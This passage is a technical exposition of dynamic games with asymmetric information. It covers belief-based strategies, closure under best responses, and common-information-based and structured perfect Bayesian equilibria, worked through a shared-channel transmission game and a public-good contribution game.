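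Copying therefore can't be part of an equilibrium, and neither can any other informative rule. Player 1 can guarantee herself 1/2 by always choosing the same action, and player 2 can do so by always making the same guess. Since their payoffs add up to 1, each gets exactly 1/2 in every equilibrium. If the action revealed anything about the bit, player 2 could get more than 1/2.

After a hidden deviation there are two beliefs to keep track of. Let γₜ¹ and γₜ² be the prescriptions that the expected belief-based strategies select at the public belief πₜ, and let γ̃ₜ¹ be the one player 1 really uses. Player 2 computes

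πₜ₊₁ = Fₜ(πₜ, γₜ¹, γₜ², zₜ₊₁),

while the true belief given the common information is

π*ₜ₊₁ = Fₜ(π*ₜ, γ̃ₜ¹, γₜ², zₜ₊₁).

Player 1 can compute both πₜ and π*ₜ. She needs πₜ to predict player 2, who acts on it even when it is false, and she may need π*ₜ to know how likely each state really is. Nayyar and colleagues argue that her virtual counterpart has a best response that depends on the pair (π*ₜ, πₜ), but may not have one that depends on πₜ alone.

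With strategy-independent beliefs, the two are always the same, so every belief-based strategy has a belief-based best response. Without this property, called closure under best responses, πₜ can't serve as the Markov state of the virtual players' game.

### A best response that needs both beliefs

Player 1 moves only once in the bit game, so she has no later decision that might require the true belief. To add one, suppose that "player 1" is two partners with a common payoff. The first sees the bit and chooses the action. The second sees only the action and, while player 2 is guessing, can bet that the guess will be wrong. If the second partner bets, the partners win 1 from player 2 if the guess is wrong and lose 1 to her if it is right.

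Player 2 expects the first partner to choose an action by tossing a coin, so her belief about the bit stays at 1/2 after either action. Suppose her strategy is to guess 0 when she holds that belief. The partners secretly agree that the first will copy the bit and the second will bet only after action 1.

| Public action | Public belief that the bit is 1 | True belief that the bit is 1 | Player 2's guess | Should the second partner bet? |
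|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

The partners expect 1/2 from wrong guesses and another 1/2 from the bet. With a belief-based strategy, the second partner would have to bet equally often after either action, because both actions lead to the same public belief. The bet would then gain nothing on average, and the partners would expect only 1/2. Their best response to a belief-based strategy is therefore not belief-based.

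The partners are like bridge players with a secret bidding convention. A single virtual player can represent both of them, just as *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) replaces each team with one player who chooses prescriptions. The same failure can occur with a single player 1 if she forgets the bit before she bets. If she remembers it, she can bet when it is 1, a rule that depends only on the public belief and her type.

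Even a player who remembers everything can't use Bayes' rule to combine her own type with the public belief if that belief gives her type probability zero. In their 2023 paper on hidden actions, Ouyang and colleagues deal with this by keeping a separate public belief for each player. Player 1's is computed as if she had chosen each action with equal probability and the others had followed their expected strategies.

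In the original bit game, player 1's version of the belief stays at 1/2 whatever she does, but player 2's version moves to 0 or 1 if he expects her to copy the bit. Both players can compute both versions, and player 1 can always combine hers with the bit she saw. Ouyang and colleagues prove that closure holds again once the rule for updating these beliefs is fixed, although an equilibrium of this kind may not exist.

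Their result concerns a single player who has a perfect memory and deviates alone, so it doesn't cover a joint deviation by the two partners. For games between teams whose members share information after a delay, *Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* (2021) supplements the common-information belief with some past actions and observations.

### One type's best action depends on the other's

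Strategy dependence also complicates the choice of a prescription. Let p be the probability that player 1 chooses action 1 when the bit is 1, and q the probability that she does so when the bit is 0. If player 2 knows p and q, she guesses the likelier bit after each action and is right with probability

½ max(p, q) + ½ max(1 − p, 1 − q) = ½(1 + |p − q|).

A team wants to maximize this. The best p is 1 if q is 0 and 0 if q is 1, so the team can't decide what to do when the bit is 1 without deciding what to do when it is 0.

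For a team, strategy-dependent beliefs only mean more computation. If there are two members, each with ten types and two actions, the coordinator has to compare 2²⁰ (about a million) pairs of prescriptions at each belief.

Among rivals, the calculation can also give the wrong answer. If player 2 knew p and q, player 1 would expect ½(1 − |p − q|), and reversing the bit would earn her nothing. But if player 2 wrongly assumes that player 1 copies the bit, player 1 expects

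½(1 − p) + ½q,

and reversing it earns her 1. In this expression each type has its own term, so player 1 can choose the two actions separately. The prescription she chooses no longer affects how player 2 interprets her actions.

Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015) explain in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games* that a player whose opponents use belief-based strategies doesn't face a Markov decision problem if her own choice of prescription also changes the belief update. Fixing the update rule in advance, using the equilibrium prescriptions including her own, makes her problem a Markov decision problem.

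### Announcing the rules

Another possible remedy is to let the virtual players see each other's past prescriptions. They could then always compute the true belief, and nobody could deviate secretly. Nayyar and colleagues show that this works for teams.

Extra information can't lower the best reward a team can achieve, since its members could ignore it. The team can also follow the best strategies for the game with announcements when there are no announcements, because each virtual player can work out what the other was supposed to choose. If everyone complies, the actions and rewards are the same, so the team can achieve the best reward possible with announcements using only its original information.

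For rivals, an analyst also has to check what happens when someone doesn't comply. Suppose player 1 announces that she will choose her action by tossing a coin. Every guess is then equally good for player 2, including the guess that the bit equals the action. If player 2 plans to guess this way, player 1's expected payoffs are as follows.

| What player 1 does | With announcements | Without announcements |
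|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Reverses the bit | 0 | 1 |

With announcements, player 2 would learn of the reversal and adjust her guess, so player 1 has no reason to switch and the strategies form an equilibrium. Without announcements, player 1 gains by switching, so the strategies are not an equilibrium.

In this game, player 2 could avoid the problem with a belief-based strategy, since she would make the same guess after both actions. This doesn't always help. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample using a version of rock-paper-scissors. The winner gets 1 from the loser, or 2 if either player chose scissors. In the only equilibrium, both players choose rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2.

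Suppose player 1 moves first and announces these probabilities but not her actual move. Player 2 then has only one possible belief about the move, and all her replies have an expected payoff of 0. She could always choose scissors, because if player 1 switched to rock to punish her, player 2 would hear about the new rule and adapt. Sokota and colleagues describe the later player as able to "slack off". Without announcements, player 1 could choose rock every time against a player 2 who always chooses scissors and win 2, the most anyone can win in this game.

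Their remedy is to change the payoffs slightly so that players benefit from randomizing. With a suitable bonus, every continuation has exactly one equilibrium, which leaves player 2 no equally good alternatives. Sokota and colleagues prove that the equilibrium with announcements is then also the equilibrium without them, under the modified payoffs. In the original game, an opponent can exploit these strategies by at most

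αT |log ε|,

where α is the size of the bonus, T is the number of moves and ε is the smallest probability in the reference strategy that the bonus favours. In rock-paper-scissors, with α = 0.01 and equal reference probabilities, the limit is about 0.022.

In their experiment with this game, an algorithm without the bonus solved the version with announcements, but an opponent could exploit its strategies in the version without announcements. When they gradually reduced the bonus to zero, the strategies approached an equilibrium of the original game. The theoretical result covers zero-sum games between two players or two teams, and Sokota and colleagues leave open whether a weaker form holds for other games.

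## Two transmitters sharing a channel: common-information-based perfect Bayesian equilibrium

In the game with two partners and a bet, the best response depended on both the true belief and the public one. Ouyang and colleagues (2015) describe a class of games where a player needs only the public belief and her own type to choose a best response. Their solution concept is common-information-based perfect Bayesian equilibrium (CIB-PBE). An analyst can look for a CIB-PBE by backward induction even though players signal. Their example has two transmitters that share a channel.

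### Independent types and public actions

This section uses the same model as the signaling-free belief. All actions are public. Player i's private type xⁱ is initially independent of the other types and, given everyone's actions, evolves independently of them. After each period, everyone also sees a noisy signal yⁱ of each player's type. Payoffs can depend on all types and actions and on a public state, and each player maximizes their expected total payoff.

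The types remain independent given the public record, because a player's action depends only on her own type and on public information. The public belief πₜ therefore splits into a separate belief πₜⁱ about each player. A player's own type gives her no further information about the others' types, so her belief about them is the public one. In the binary game with one-step delayed sharing, by contrast, player 1 could use the state she saw to predict player 2's reading.

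### The update rule

Suppose everyone expects player i to use the prescription γⁱ. After the actions a and the signal yⁱ, Bayes' rule gives

πₜ₊₁ⁱ(x′) = Σₓ P(x′ | x, a) P(yⁱ | x, a) γⁱ(aⁱ | x) πₜⁱ(x) / Σₓ P(yⁱ | x, a) γⁱ(aⁱ | x) πₜⁱ(x).

This is the update Fₜ for one player's type. Ouyang and colleagues turn it into a rule that no longer has prescriptions among its inputs. At each belief πₜ, a belief-based strategy profile selects certain prescriptions γₜ*, and filling these in gives

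Fₜ*(πₜ, zₜ₊₁) = Fₜ(πₜ, γₜ*, zₜ₊₁).

An update rule F* is consistent with the profile if it satisfies this equation wherever Bayes' rule applies. Bayes' rule does not apply when the denominator is zero, which happens if no type that the public considers possible would have led to what everyone saw. In that case, F* only has to exclude the types that the signaling-free belief rules out, so every belief-based profile has at least one consistent update rule.

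Since the signaling-free belief determines which types are possible after an unexpected action, Ouyang and colleagues let strategies and update rules depend on it as well as on πₜ and the public state. The formulas here leave out these extra inputs. The update works player by player, so if player 2 does something unexpected, Bayes' rule still applies to player 1's type.

### What a deviation can't change

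As in the bit game, the other players interpret a player's actions using the prescription they expect from her. If she deviates, her actions change but the update rule stays the same.

Suppose player 2 uses a belief-based strategy and both players update the public belief with F*. Whatever strategy player 1 has been using, even one that depends on the whole history, her belief about player 2's type is πₜ², because the formula for πₜ² contains player 2's prescription and not hers. Her past actions may have changed player 2's type, but those actions are public and the formula accounts for them.

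If player 1 now takes action a¹, her expected payoff for the period is

Σ πₜ²(x²) γ²(a² | x²) u¹(x¹, x², a¹, a²),

summed over player 2's types and actions. Player 2's prescription γ² depends only on πₜ, so this payoff depends only on player 1's type, the public belief and a¹. The same is true of the probabilities of her next type and the next public belief. She therefore has an ordinary Markov decision problem, whose state is the pair (x¹, πₜ). She observes both parts of it, so she has a best response that uses nothing else.

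This restores closure under best responses. After a deviation, the true belief and the public one can still differ, but only about player 1's type, which she knows. In the betting game, by contrast, the second partner hadn't seen the bit. Independence also lets player 1 use πₜ² without conditioning on her own type, so it doesn't matter if the public belief gives her actual type probability zero.

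*A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part II* (Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis, 2018) extends the argument to games with hidden actions, noisy private observations and types that aren't independent. The extension relies on Witsenhausen's policy independence result for a single controller, which also holds for a player's own past strategy. Broadly, it also requires that everyone can detect, from the common information, any deviation that one player can detect.

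They describe the result by saying that a player can't mislead the others by deviating. This is true only in the sense that she doesn't need to track any extra beliefs to work out her best response. A transmitter can still hold back a packet and make her rival think that her queue is probably empty.

### A fixed point in every period

Closure makes backward induction possible again. The function Vₜⁱ(xⁱ, π) is player i's expected payoff from period t onward when her type is xⁱ and the public belief is π. It is zero after the last period. Working backward from period T, the analyst does the following for each possible belief π.

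1. Set up a stage game where the types have the prior π and player i's payoff is uⁱ(x, a) + Vₜ₊₁ⁱ(xⁱ′, Fₜ*(π, zₜ₊₁)), with xⁱ′ as her next type.
2. Find prescriptions γ* and an update rule F* such that γ* is an equilibrium of the stage game and F* is consistent with γ*.
3. Record γ*, F* and each type's expected payoff.

The second step is circular because the prescriptions determine how the public belief responds to actions, this response affects the payoffs, and the payoffs determine which prescriptions are optimal. So the analyst has to solve for the prescriptions and the update rule together, as a fixed point. In the last period there is no next belief, so the analyst only has to solve an ordinary stage game.

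Ouyang and colleagues prove that any solution of this procedure is a CIB-PBE, and therefore a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of the whole game. Given F* and the other players' strategies, the stage-game condition requires each type's action to maximize the sum of her current payoff and her continuation value. This is the dynamic programming equation for her Markov decision problem, so she cannot do better by switching to another strategy after any history.

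This is easier than a direct search because each fixed point involves only one period. The analyst has already recorded what happens next for every possible belief, so she doesn't need to know how earlier and later strategies affect each other. Ouyang and colleagues compare the difficulty of solving for each fixed point to finding a PBE in a two-period game. The procedure doesn't guarantee that a fixed point exists, and when there are several, different choices lead to different equilibria.

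*Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* also computes beliefs and strategies jointly, for two-player zero-sum games with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic payoffs.

### The channel game

Each transmitter has a queue with room for one packet. In each period she may transmit her packet, if she has one. If only one player transmits, the packet gets through and leaves her queue. If both transmit, the packets collide and stay in their queues. Both players see who transmitted. A player's type is whether her queue holds a packet, which only she knows.

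A new packet then arrives at each queue with probability 1/2, independently. If the queue is still full, its owner loses the new packet at a cost of 2, so failing to clear a full queue has an expected cost of 1. Both players get a reward of 1 when a packet gets through, whoever sent it. Both therefore want a packet to get through, but each prefers that it be her own. Each player maximizes her expected total rewards minus costs over two periods.

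For a player who has a packet, the expected payoffs in one period are as follows.

| Her action | Other player transmits | Other player is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Transmit | −1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0 | −1 |

A player with an empty queue can only wait. She gets 1 if the other player transmits and 0 otherwise.

### The second period

Let r be the probability that the other player transmits. A player with a packet expects −r + (1 − r) = 1 − 2r from transmitting, and −(1 − r) = r − 1 from waiting. She is indifferent when

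1 − 2r = r − 1, so r = 2/3.

She prefers to transmit below 2/3 and to wait above it. The general threshold is (1 + cp)/(2 + cp), where p is the arrival probability and c is the dropping cost. It rises towards 1 as c increases, because only a successful transmission makes room for a new packet.

Write π¹ and π² for the public probabilities that players 1 and 2 have a packet. Ouyang and colleagues use the following equilibrium.

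| Public belief | Player 1, if she has a packet | Player 2, if she has a packet | Player 1's value with a packet | Player 1's value without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 2/3 | Transmits | Transmits | 1 − 2π² | π² |
| π¹ below 2/3, π² at least 2/3 | Waits | Transmits | π² − 1 | π² |
| π¹ at least 2/3, π² below 2/3 | Transmits | Waits | 1 | 0 |
| Both at least 2/3 | Transmits with probability (2/3)/π¹ | Transmits with probability (2/3)/π² | −1/3 | 2/3 |

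If both probabilities are below 2/3, the risk of a collision is too low for either player to wait. If exactly one is above 2/3, the player more likely to have a packet transmits and the other waits. If both are above 2/3, each player randomizes so that her overall probability of transmitting is 2/3, which makes the other indifferent. This last case also has two equilibria in which one player transmits and the other waits. In the other cases, the equilibrium is unique unless one of the probabilities is exactly 2/3.

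### What silence reveals

Some actions in the first period have the same meaning under every strategy, because only a player with a packet can transmit. After a collision, both queues are certainly full. After a successful transmission, the sender's queue is empty until the next arrival, so the belief that she has a packet is 1/2.

Silence is different. Let π be the public probability that a player has a packet in the first period, and let β be the probability with which everyone expects her to transmit it. She is silent with probability 1 − πβ. If she kept a packet, her queue will still be full next period. If her queue was empty, it will be full with probability 1/2. The belief after silence is therefore

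[π(1 − β) + (1 − π)/2] / (1 − πβ).

When π = 1/2, this simplifies to (3 − 2β)/(4 − 2β). It equals 3/4 if everyone expects her to hold her packet back, 2/3 if they expect her to transmit half the time, and 1/2 if they expect her always to transmit.

The formula fails when π and β are both 1. Everyone is then certain that she has a packet and will transmit it, so Bayes' rule gives 0/0 if she is silent. The signaling-free belief is 1, because a packet that she doesn't send stays in her queue. This is the only belief that consistency allows.

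### Solving the first period

Ouyang and colleagues solve the first period numerically. For each pair of prior beliefs, they look for two transmission probabilities, β¹ and β², that are optimal when the belief after silence is computed from those same probabilities. When each queue has a prior probability of 1/2 of being full, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

Suppose player 2 transmits whenever she has a packet, and player 1 has one. If player 1 transmits too, there is a collision half the time. She then gets −1 now and −1/3 in the second period, when both queues are known to be full, for a total of −4/3. Otherwise her packet gets through and she gets 1. Both beliefs are then 1/2, and her second-period value is 0 if a new packet arrives and 1/2 if it doesn't, which averages 1/4. Her expected total from transmitting is

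(−4/3 + 5/4)/2 = −1/24.

If she waits, her first-period payoff is 0 or −1, an average of −1/2. Her second-period payoff depends on how player 2 interprets her silence.

| What player 2 expects of player 1 | Belief after player 1's silence | Player 1's total if she transmits | Player 1's total if she waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| She transmits any packet | 1/2 | −1/24 | −1/2 |
| She holds any packet back | 3/4 | −1/24 | 1/2 |

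In the first row, player 2 takes silence as proof that player 1's queue was empty. If player 1 holds her packet back, player 2 still thinks there is only a 1/2 chance that she has one, and transmits against her in the second period. Player 1 therefore does better by transmitting at once, as player 2 expects.

In the second row, silence reveals nothing about the first period, but new arrivals raise the belief to 3/4. This gives player 1 the right of way in the second period, which is worth 1 to her, so she waits, again as expected.

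Whether player 1 is expected to transmit or to wait, her best choice is to do what is expected. Player 2 is willing to transmit in either case. For instance, when player 1 waits, player 2 expects 5/4 from transmitting a packet and −5/4 from waiting.

With the roles reversed, there is a third solution. Given the second-period equilibrium in the table, these are the only three.

| First-period behaviour with a packet | Player 1's expected total | Player 2's expected total |
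|---|---|---|
| Both transmit | 17/48 | 17/48 |
| Player 1 waits, player 2 transmits | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Player 1 transmits, player 2 waits | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Each total is an average over whether the player starts with a packet. In the second and third solutions the players take turns, so they never collide, and each gets more than twice as much as when both transmit. But all three solutions are CIB-PBE, and the algorithm has no step that selects the better ones.

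### Where the value function jumps

A small change in belief can make a large difference to payoffs. Suppose π² is 1/2 and π¹ rises past 2/3 in the second period. Just below 2/3, both players transmit their packets, and player 1's value with a packet is 0. At 2/3, player 2 starts to wait, and that value rises to 1. If player 1 has no packet, her value falls from 1/2 to 0 because she loses the reward from player 2's transmissions.

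Other jumps occur where both beliefs can be above 2/3. With π¹ at 0.8, player 1's value with a packet falls from 1 to −1/3 as π² reaches 2/3. An analyst could avoid this jump by choosing the equilibrium in which player 1 keeps the right of way, but not the jump from 0 to 1, because the equilibrium is unique on both sides of that one.

Tavafoghi and colleagues prove that the joint problem for a period has a solution if the next period's value function is continuous in the belief. They conjecture that one can always choose stage-game equilibria that make it continuous. The unavoidable jump is a counterexample to this conjecture. The channel game itself violates their assumption that every state is possible after any actions, but adding a small chance of losing or gaining a packet between periods would fix that without changing the last period's payoffs.

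Because beliefs depend on strategies, a jump in the second period also affects the first. Suppose again that both queues start full with probability 1/2 and that player 2 transmits any packet. As player 1's expected transmission probability β¹ rises past 1/2, the belief after her silence falls below 2/3, and the value of waiting drops from 1/2 to −1/2. The value of transmitting stays at −1/24, so her best response switches from waiting to transmitting.

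This switch is harmless because she prefers to wait when β¹ is low and to transmit when it is high. If the switch went the other way, no value of β¹ would be self-consistent, even with randomization. Standard existence proofs rule out such gaps by assuming that payoffs change continuously with strategies, but payoffs are discontinuous here.

A suitable choice of strategy at the threshold can sometimes supply the missing equilibrium. When π¹ is 2/3, player 2 is indifferent in the second period. If she then transmits a packet with probability 13/24 instead of waiting, player 1's value from waiting in the first period is also −1/24. It is then an equilibrium for player 1 to transmit with probability 1/2 in the first period while player 2 always transmits. So an equilibrium of the whole game can depend on what players do at a single belief.

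### The same period with disclosure

Now suppose the players reveal their queues at the end of the first period, before the new packets arrive. This is one-step delayed sharing, so beliefs are strategy-independent. If a player was silent, everyone learns whether she was holding a packet. The next belief is 1 if she was and 1/2 if she wasn't, whatever anyone expected her to do.

The analyst can now write down player 1's total payoffs before considering any first-period strategy. If player 1 has a packet, the payoffs are as follows.

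| Player 1's action | Player 2 transmits | Player 2 holds a packet back | Player 2 has no packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmit | −4/3 | 3/2 | 5/4 |
| Wait | 1 | −4/3 | 0 |

The remaining game is an ordinary one-period Bayesian game. Each player is indifferent about transmitting if the other transmits a packet with probability 49/62, or about 0.79, so it is an equilibrium for both to transmit with that probability. The two equilibria where the players take turns also remain.

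With disclosure, it is no longer an equilibrium for both players always to transmit. A player with a packet would rather wait, because everyone then learns that her queue is full and she gets priority in the second period. Without disclosure, she couldn't prove that she had held a packet back.

The second-period values still jump at 2/3, but this is no longer a problem because the numbers in the table don't change with the players' strategies. Expected payoffs are therefore continuous in the transmission probabilities, so an equilibrium must exist. The existence proof by Nayyar and colleagues works for the same reason.

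Unlike the algorithm for strategy-independent beliefs, the algorithm for CIB-PBE records a separate value for each of a player's types. With strategy-independent beliefs, Vₜⁱ(π) can average over the types, because the public belief is correct even after the player deviates. In the channel game without disclosure, this average could be wrong. If everyone expects player 1 to transmit but she secretly holds her packet back, the public probability that she has a packet in the second period is 1/2. Averaging over her types would give her a second-period value of 1/4, but she knows that her queue is full, and her actual value is 0.

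Disclosure also reduces the number of second-period stage games. Each player's probability of having a packet can only be 1/2 or 1, so there are four possible public beliefs. Without disclosure, and with the same prior, the belief after silence can be anywhere from 1/2 to 3/4, depending on a strategy the analyst hasn't found yet. She has to solve the second period for that whole range before starting on the first.

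## Contributing to a public good: structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium

While Ouyang and colleagues were developing CIB-PBE, Vasal and colleagues independently developed a closely related concept, structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium (SPBE). It is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which each player's action depends only on the public belief and her own current type. Their main example is the public-good game with permanent private costs.

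As in the channel game, types are independent, all actions are public, and players maximize expected total reward.

### Three kinds of strategy

Vasal and colleagues arrive at SPBE by narrowing what a strategy may use:

- the whole public history and all of the player's types so far, gₜⁱ(aⁱ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, x₁ⁱ, …, xₜⁱ);
- the whole public history and her current type, gₜⁱ(aⁱ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, xₜⁱ);
- the public belief and her current type, gₜⁱ(aⁱ | πₜ, xₜⁱ).

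A player loses nothing by ignoring her earlier types. Given the public history, those types carry no information about the other players, and given her current type, they don't affect current rewards or future types. She can therefore replace her rule with its average over the earlier types she might have had, without changing the joint probabilities of current types and actions, whatever the others do.

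Vasal and colleagues prove that replacing the public history with the belief preserves every combination of expected payoffs, but their proof draws all the players' prescriptions from one joint lottery. Without a shared lottery, the result can fail. Suppose everyone knows that both players have the low cost L, and only contributions in period 2 count. The players could each toss a coin to choose an action in period 1, and agree that player 1 contributes in period 2 if the actions matched and player 2 contributes if they didn't. Each player's expected payoff is then 1 − L/2. The belief never changes in this game, so belief-based strategies can't depend on the period 1 actions. If the players randomize separately in period 2, sometimes both or neither will contribute, and they can't both get 1 − L/2.

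Even with a shared lottery, converting an equilibrium may not produce another equilibrium. Player 2's converted strategy averages her prescriptions over all the public histories that lead to the same belief. The probabilities of those histories, and the belief each leads to, also depend on player 1's strategy. If player 1 alone deviates in the original game, both players' converted strategies can therefore change. So even if no one gains by deviating alone in the original game, someone might gain by doing so in the converted one. Vasal and colleagues leave open how the two sets of equilibria are related.

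### A backward pass and a forward pass

The algorithm first works backward from the last period. For every possible belief π, including beliefs that may never arise, it looks for a profile of prescriptions γ* such that, for each player i and each type xⁱ, the lottery γ*ⁱ(· | xⁱ) maximizes

E[ uⁱ(Xₜ, Aₜ) + Vₜ₊₁ⁱ(Xₜ₊₁ⁱ, Fₜ(π, γ*, Aₜ)) | π, xⁱ ].

The maximum becomes Vₜⁱ(xⁱ, π), and the analyst moves to the previous period. The result is a table or function that gives the prescriptions for each belief and period.

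The forward pass then produces the strategies and beliefs. It starts from the prior, looks up the prescriptions for that belief, and uses them to compute the next belief after each possible combination of actions. It repeats this for every public history up to the last period.

An ordinary dynamic program for player i would look almost the same. She would choose her lottery to maximize

E[ uⁱ(Xₜ, Aₜ) + Vₜ₊₁ⁱ(Xₜ₊₁ⁱ, Fₜ(π, γ̃ⁱ, γ*⁻ⁱ, Aₜ)) | π, xⁱ ],

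where γ̃ⁱ is her prescription after the change she is considering, and γ*⁻ⁱ stands for the other players' prescriptions. The only difference is in the belief update. The ordinary program assumes that the others will notice her change and reinterpret her actions. In the equation for SPBE, they go on using γ*ⁱ, as they must if they can't see the change.

*Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states* (Vasal, 2018) explains why this is the right test. Checking sequential rationality only requires ruling out one-period deviations. A deviating player already knows her type, so she changes only the lottery for that type, not her whole prescription. Afterwards she uses the same public belief as everyone else to predict what they will do.

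γ* is both the solution and an input to the belief update, so the analyst can't find it by maximizing. She has to guess γ* and check that it is optimal when everyone expects it. With two players, two types each and two actions, a guess consists of four probabilities. Each is 0, 1 or in between, which gives 3⁴ = 81 cases. In the 16 cases without randomization, the analyst only has to check that no type would gain by switching actions. In the other 65, she also has to solve for between one and four unknown probabilities. The number of cases grows exponentially with the total number of types. The work grows only linearly with the number of periods, but each period's problem can be hard to solve.

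### What the algorithm finds

Vasal and colleagues prove that if the backward pass has a solution in every period, the strategies and beliefs from the forward pass form a PBE. The theorem allows a deviating player to use any strategy, including one that depends on the whole history.

They also prove the converse, that every SPBE satisfies the backward equation at each belief that some public history leads to. An analyst who carried every solution forward would therefore find every SPBE.

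Both results take the update rule as given, including what it does after a surprise. If no type that the public considers possible would have taken player i's action, Vasal and colleagues use

πₜ₊₁ⁱ(x′) = Σₓ P(x′ | x, a) πₜⁱ(x).

After a surprise action, the public accounts for the action's effect on the type but doesn't treat the action as evidence about the type. The resulting belief still reflects what the public learned before the surprise, so it differs slightly from the signaling-free belief, which ignores the evidence in all past actions.

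Vasal and colleagues note that a different rule would produce a different set of equilibria. In beer–quiche, their rule gives the signaling-free belief after an unexpected breakfast, so neither pooling equilibrium is an SPBE, and the game has no SPBE.

### The last period of the public-good game

In the two-period example, a low-cost player pays 0.2 to contribute and a high-cost player pays 1.2. Each player independently has the high cost with probability 0.1, and costs never change. As before, both players get 1 in any period in which at least one contributes. π¹ and π² denote the public probabilities that players 1 and 2, respectively, have the high cost.

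A high-cost player never contributes in the last period. A low-cost player gets 0.8 by contributing. If she waits, she gets 1 when the other player contributes, so she prefers to wait only if that has a probability above 0.8. Vasal and colleagues use this equilibrium:

| Public belief | Player 1, if low-cost | Player 2, if low-cost | Player 1's value, low cost | Player 1's value, high cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
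| Both above 0.2 | Contributes | Contributes | 0.8 | 1 − π² |
| π¹ below 0.2, π² above | Contributes | Waits | 0.8 | 0 |
| π¹ above 0.2, π² below | Waits | Contributes | 1 − π² | 1 − π² |
| Both below 0.2 | Contributes with probability 0.8/(1 − π¹) | Contributes with probability 0.8/(1 − π²) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If only one player has a reputation for low costs, she has to contribute and the other free-rides. A low-cost player would therefore like the other to think that her cost is high. If both have a reputation for low costs, there are also two equilibria in which one contributes and the other waits.

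### Who contributes first

Vasal and colleagues find an equilibrium in which player 1 never contributes in the first period and player 2 contributes exactly when her cost is low. Player 2's action therefore reveals her cost, while player 1's reveals nothing.

If player 2 contributes, everyone knows her cost is low, and the belief becomes (0.1, 0). Both players then randomize in the second period. If player 2 doesn't contribute, the belief becomes (0.1, 1), and player 1 has to contribute in the second period if her own cost is low.

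A low-cost player 2 who contributes in the first period gets 0.8 in each period, for a total of 1.6. If she abstained, player 1 would believe her cost is high. She would get nothing in the first period, because player 1 never contributes in that period, and 0.9 in the second. A high-cost player 2 gets 0.9 by abstaining and only 0.6 by contributing, even though contributing would convince player 1 that her cost is low.

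A low-cost player 1 who abstains in the first period expects 0.9 in that period and 0.8 in the second, for a total of 1.7. Contributing would give her 1.6. A high-cost player 1 has even more reason to abstain.

This last comparison depends on what player 2 believes if player 1 unexpectedly contributes. The off-path rule keeps π¹ at 0.1. If player 2 instead became certain that player 1's cost was high, player 1 could free-ride in the second period. Contributing would then give a low-cost player 1 a total of 1.78, and the equilibrium would fail. That belief would be strange, since contributing costs a high-cost player more, but Bayes' rule doesn't exclude it.

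The roles can also be reversed, and there is a symmetric equilibrium in which each low-cost player contributes with probability 20/27, or about 0.74. Each player's overall probability of contributing is then 2/3. A contribution proves that the cost is low, while abstaining raises the probability of a high cost to

0.1 / (1 − 2/3) = 0.3.

(The formula that Vasal and colleagues print gives 0.13, which doesn't agree with Bayes' rule. The difference matters because only the correct value is above 0.2.)

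A low-cost player who abstains while the other contributes therefore free-rides in both periods. If the other player contributes with probability r, abstaining gives her r + r + 0.8(1 − r) in total and contributing gives her 1.6, so she is indifferent at r = 2/3. If there were no second period, she would be indifferent at r = 0.8. The players contribute less often in the first period because abstaining also improves their position in the second.

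### Where the ordinary program goes wrong

The equilibrium in which player 1 always abstains shows why the choice of update matters. Suppose player 2 contributes whenever her cost is low. The totals for a low-cost player 1 depend on what everyone expects her to do:

| What everyone expects of a low-cost player 1 | π¹ after she abstains | Her total if she contributes | Her total if she abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
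| She abstains | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| She contributes with probability 0.6 | 0.22 | 1.6 | 1.88 |
| She always contributes | 1 | 1.6 | 1.88 |

The SPBE equation compares the two totals within each row. Abstaining is better in every row, so only the row in which everyone expects her to abstain is self-consistent.

The ordinary program moves to a different row whenever player 1 changes her plan. It gives abstaining a value of 1.7, and contributing with probability 0.6 a value of

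0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 1.88 = 1.712.

It would therefore reject the equilibrium. By contributing more than half the time, player 1 would make abstaining a credible sign of high costs, which would raise her payoff if player 2 knew about the plan. But player 2 doesn't know, so if player 1 adopted it, π¹ would still be 0.1 after she abstained, and she would get only 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 1.7 = 1.64.

### What a team would do

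Anastasopoulos uses the same game to compare rivals with a team that maximizes the sum of both rewards. The team's coordinator can use the ordinary program, which maximizes an average over the costs she doesn't know, but in a game each type has to be willing to follow her own part of the prescription.

With these costs, a team can get at least 3.41 over the two periods. In the first period, player 1 stays out and player 2 contributes if her cost is low. In the second, player 2 contributes again if her cost is low, and otherwise player 1 contributes, whatever her own cost. In the equilibrium where player 1 stays out in the first period, first-period behaviour is the same, but the players' combined total is only about 3.22.

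Most of the difference comes from the randomization in the second period. If player 2 contributed and player 1 waited whenever both had a reputation for low costs, the first-period strategies would remain optimal and the total would rise to 3.402, with player 1 gaining and player 2 losing nothing. The remaining 0.008 comes from the case where both players have high costs. The team would still have player 1 contribute in the second period, since the good is worth 2 to the players together, but in the game she won't contribute because her cost of 1.2 exceeds her own benefit of 1.

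### Playing forever

In a game without a last period, there is nowhere for backward induction to start. Vasal and colleagues assume that rewards and the laws of motion stay the same over time and that players discount later rewards by a factor δ per period. They look for a single function Vⁱ and a single mapping from beliefs to prescriptions that satisfy

Vⁱ(xⁱ, π) = max E[ uⁱ(X, A) + δVⁱ(Xⁱ′, F(π, γ*, A)) | π, xⁱ ],

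with γ*ⁱ attaining the maximum for every player and type. The analyst now has to find the values and the prescriptions together. For a single decision-maker, repeated updating of the value function would converge to the answer, but the usual proof of this requires a true maximization.

If there is a bounded solution, it gives a PBE. To prove this, Vasal and colleagues cut the game off after T periods and give each player a final payoff of Vⁱ. The solution satisfies the backward equations of this shorter game, so no player can gain by deviating in it. The effect of the cut-off shrinks in proportion to δᵀ.

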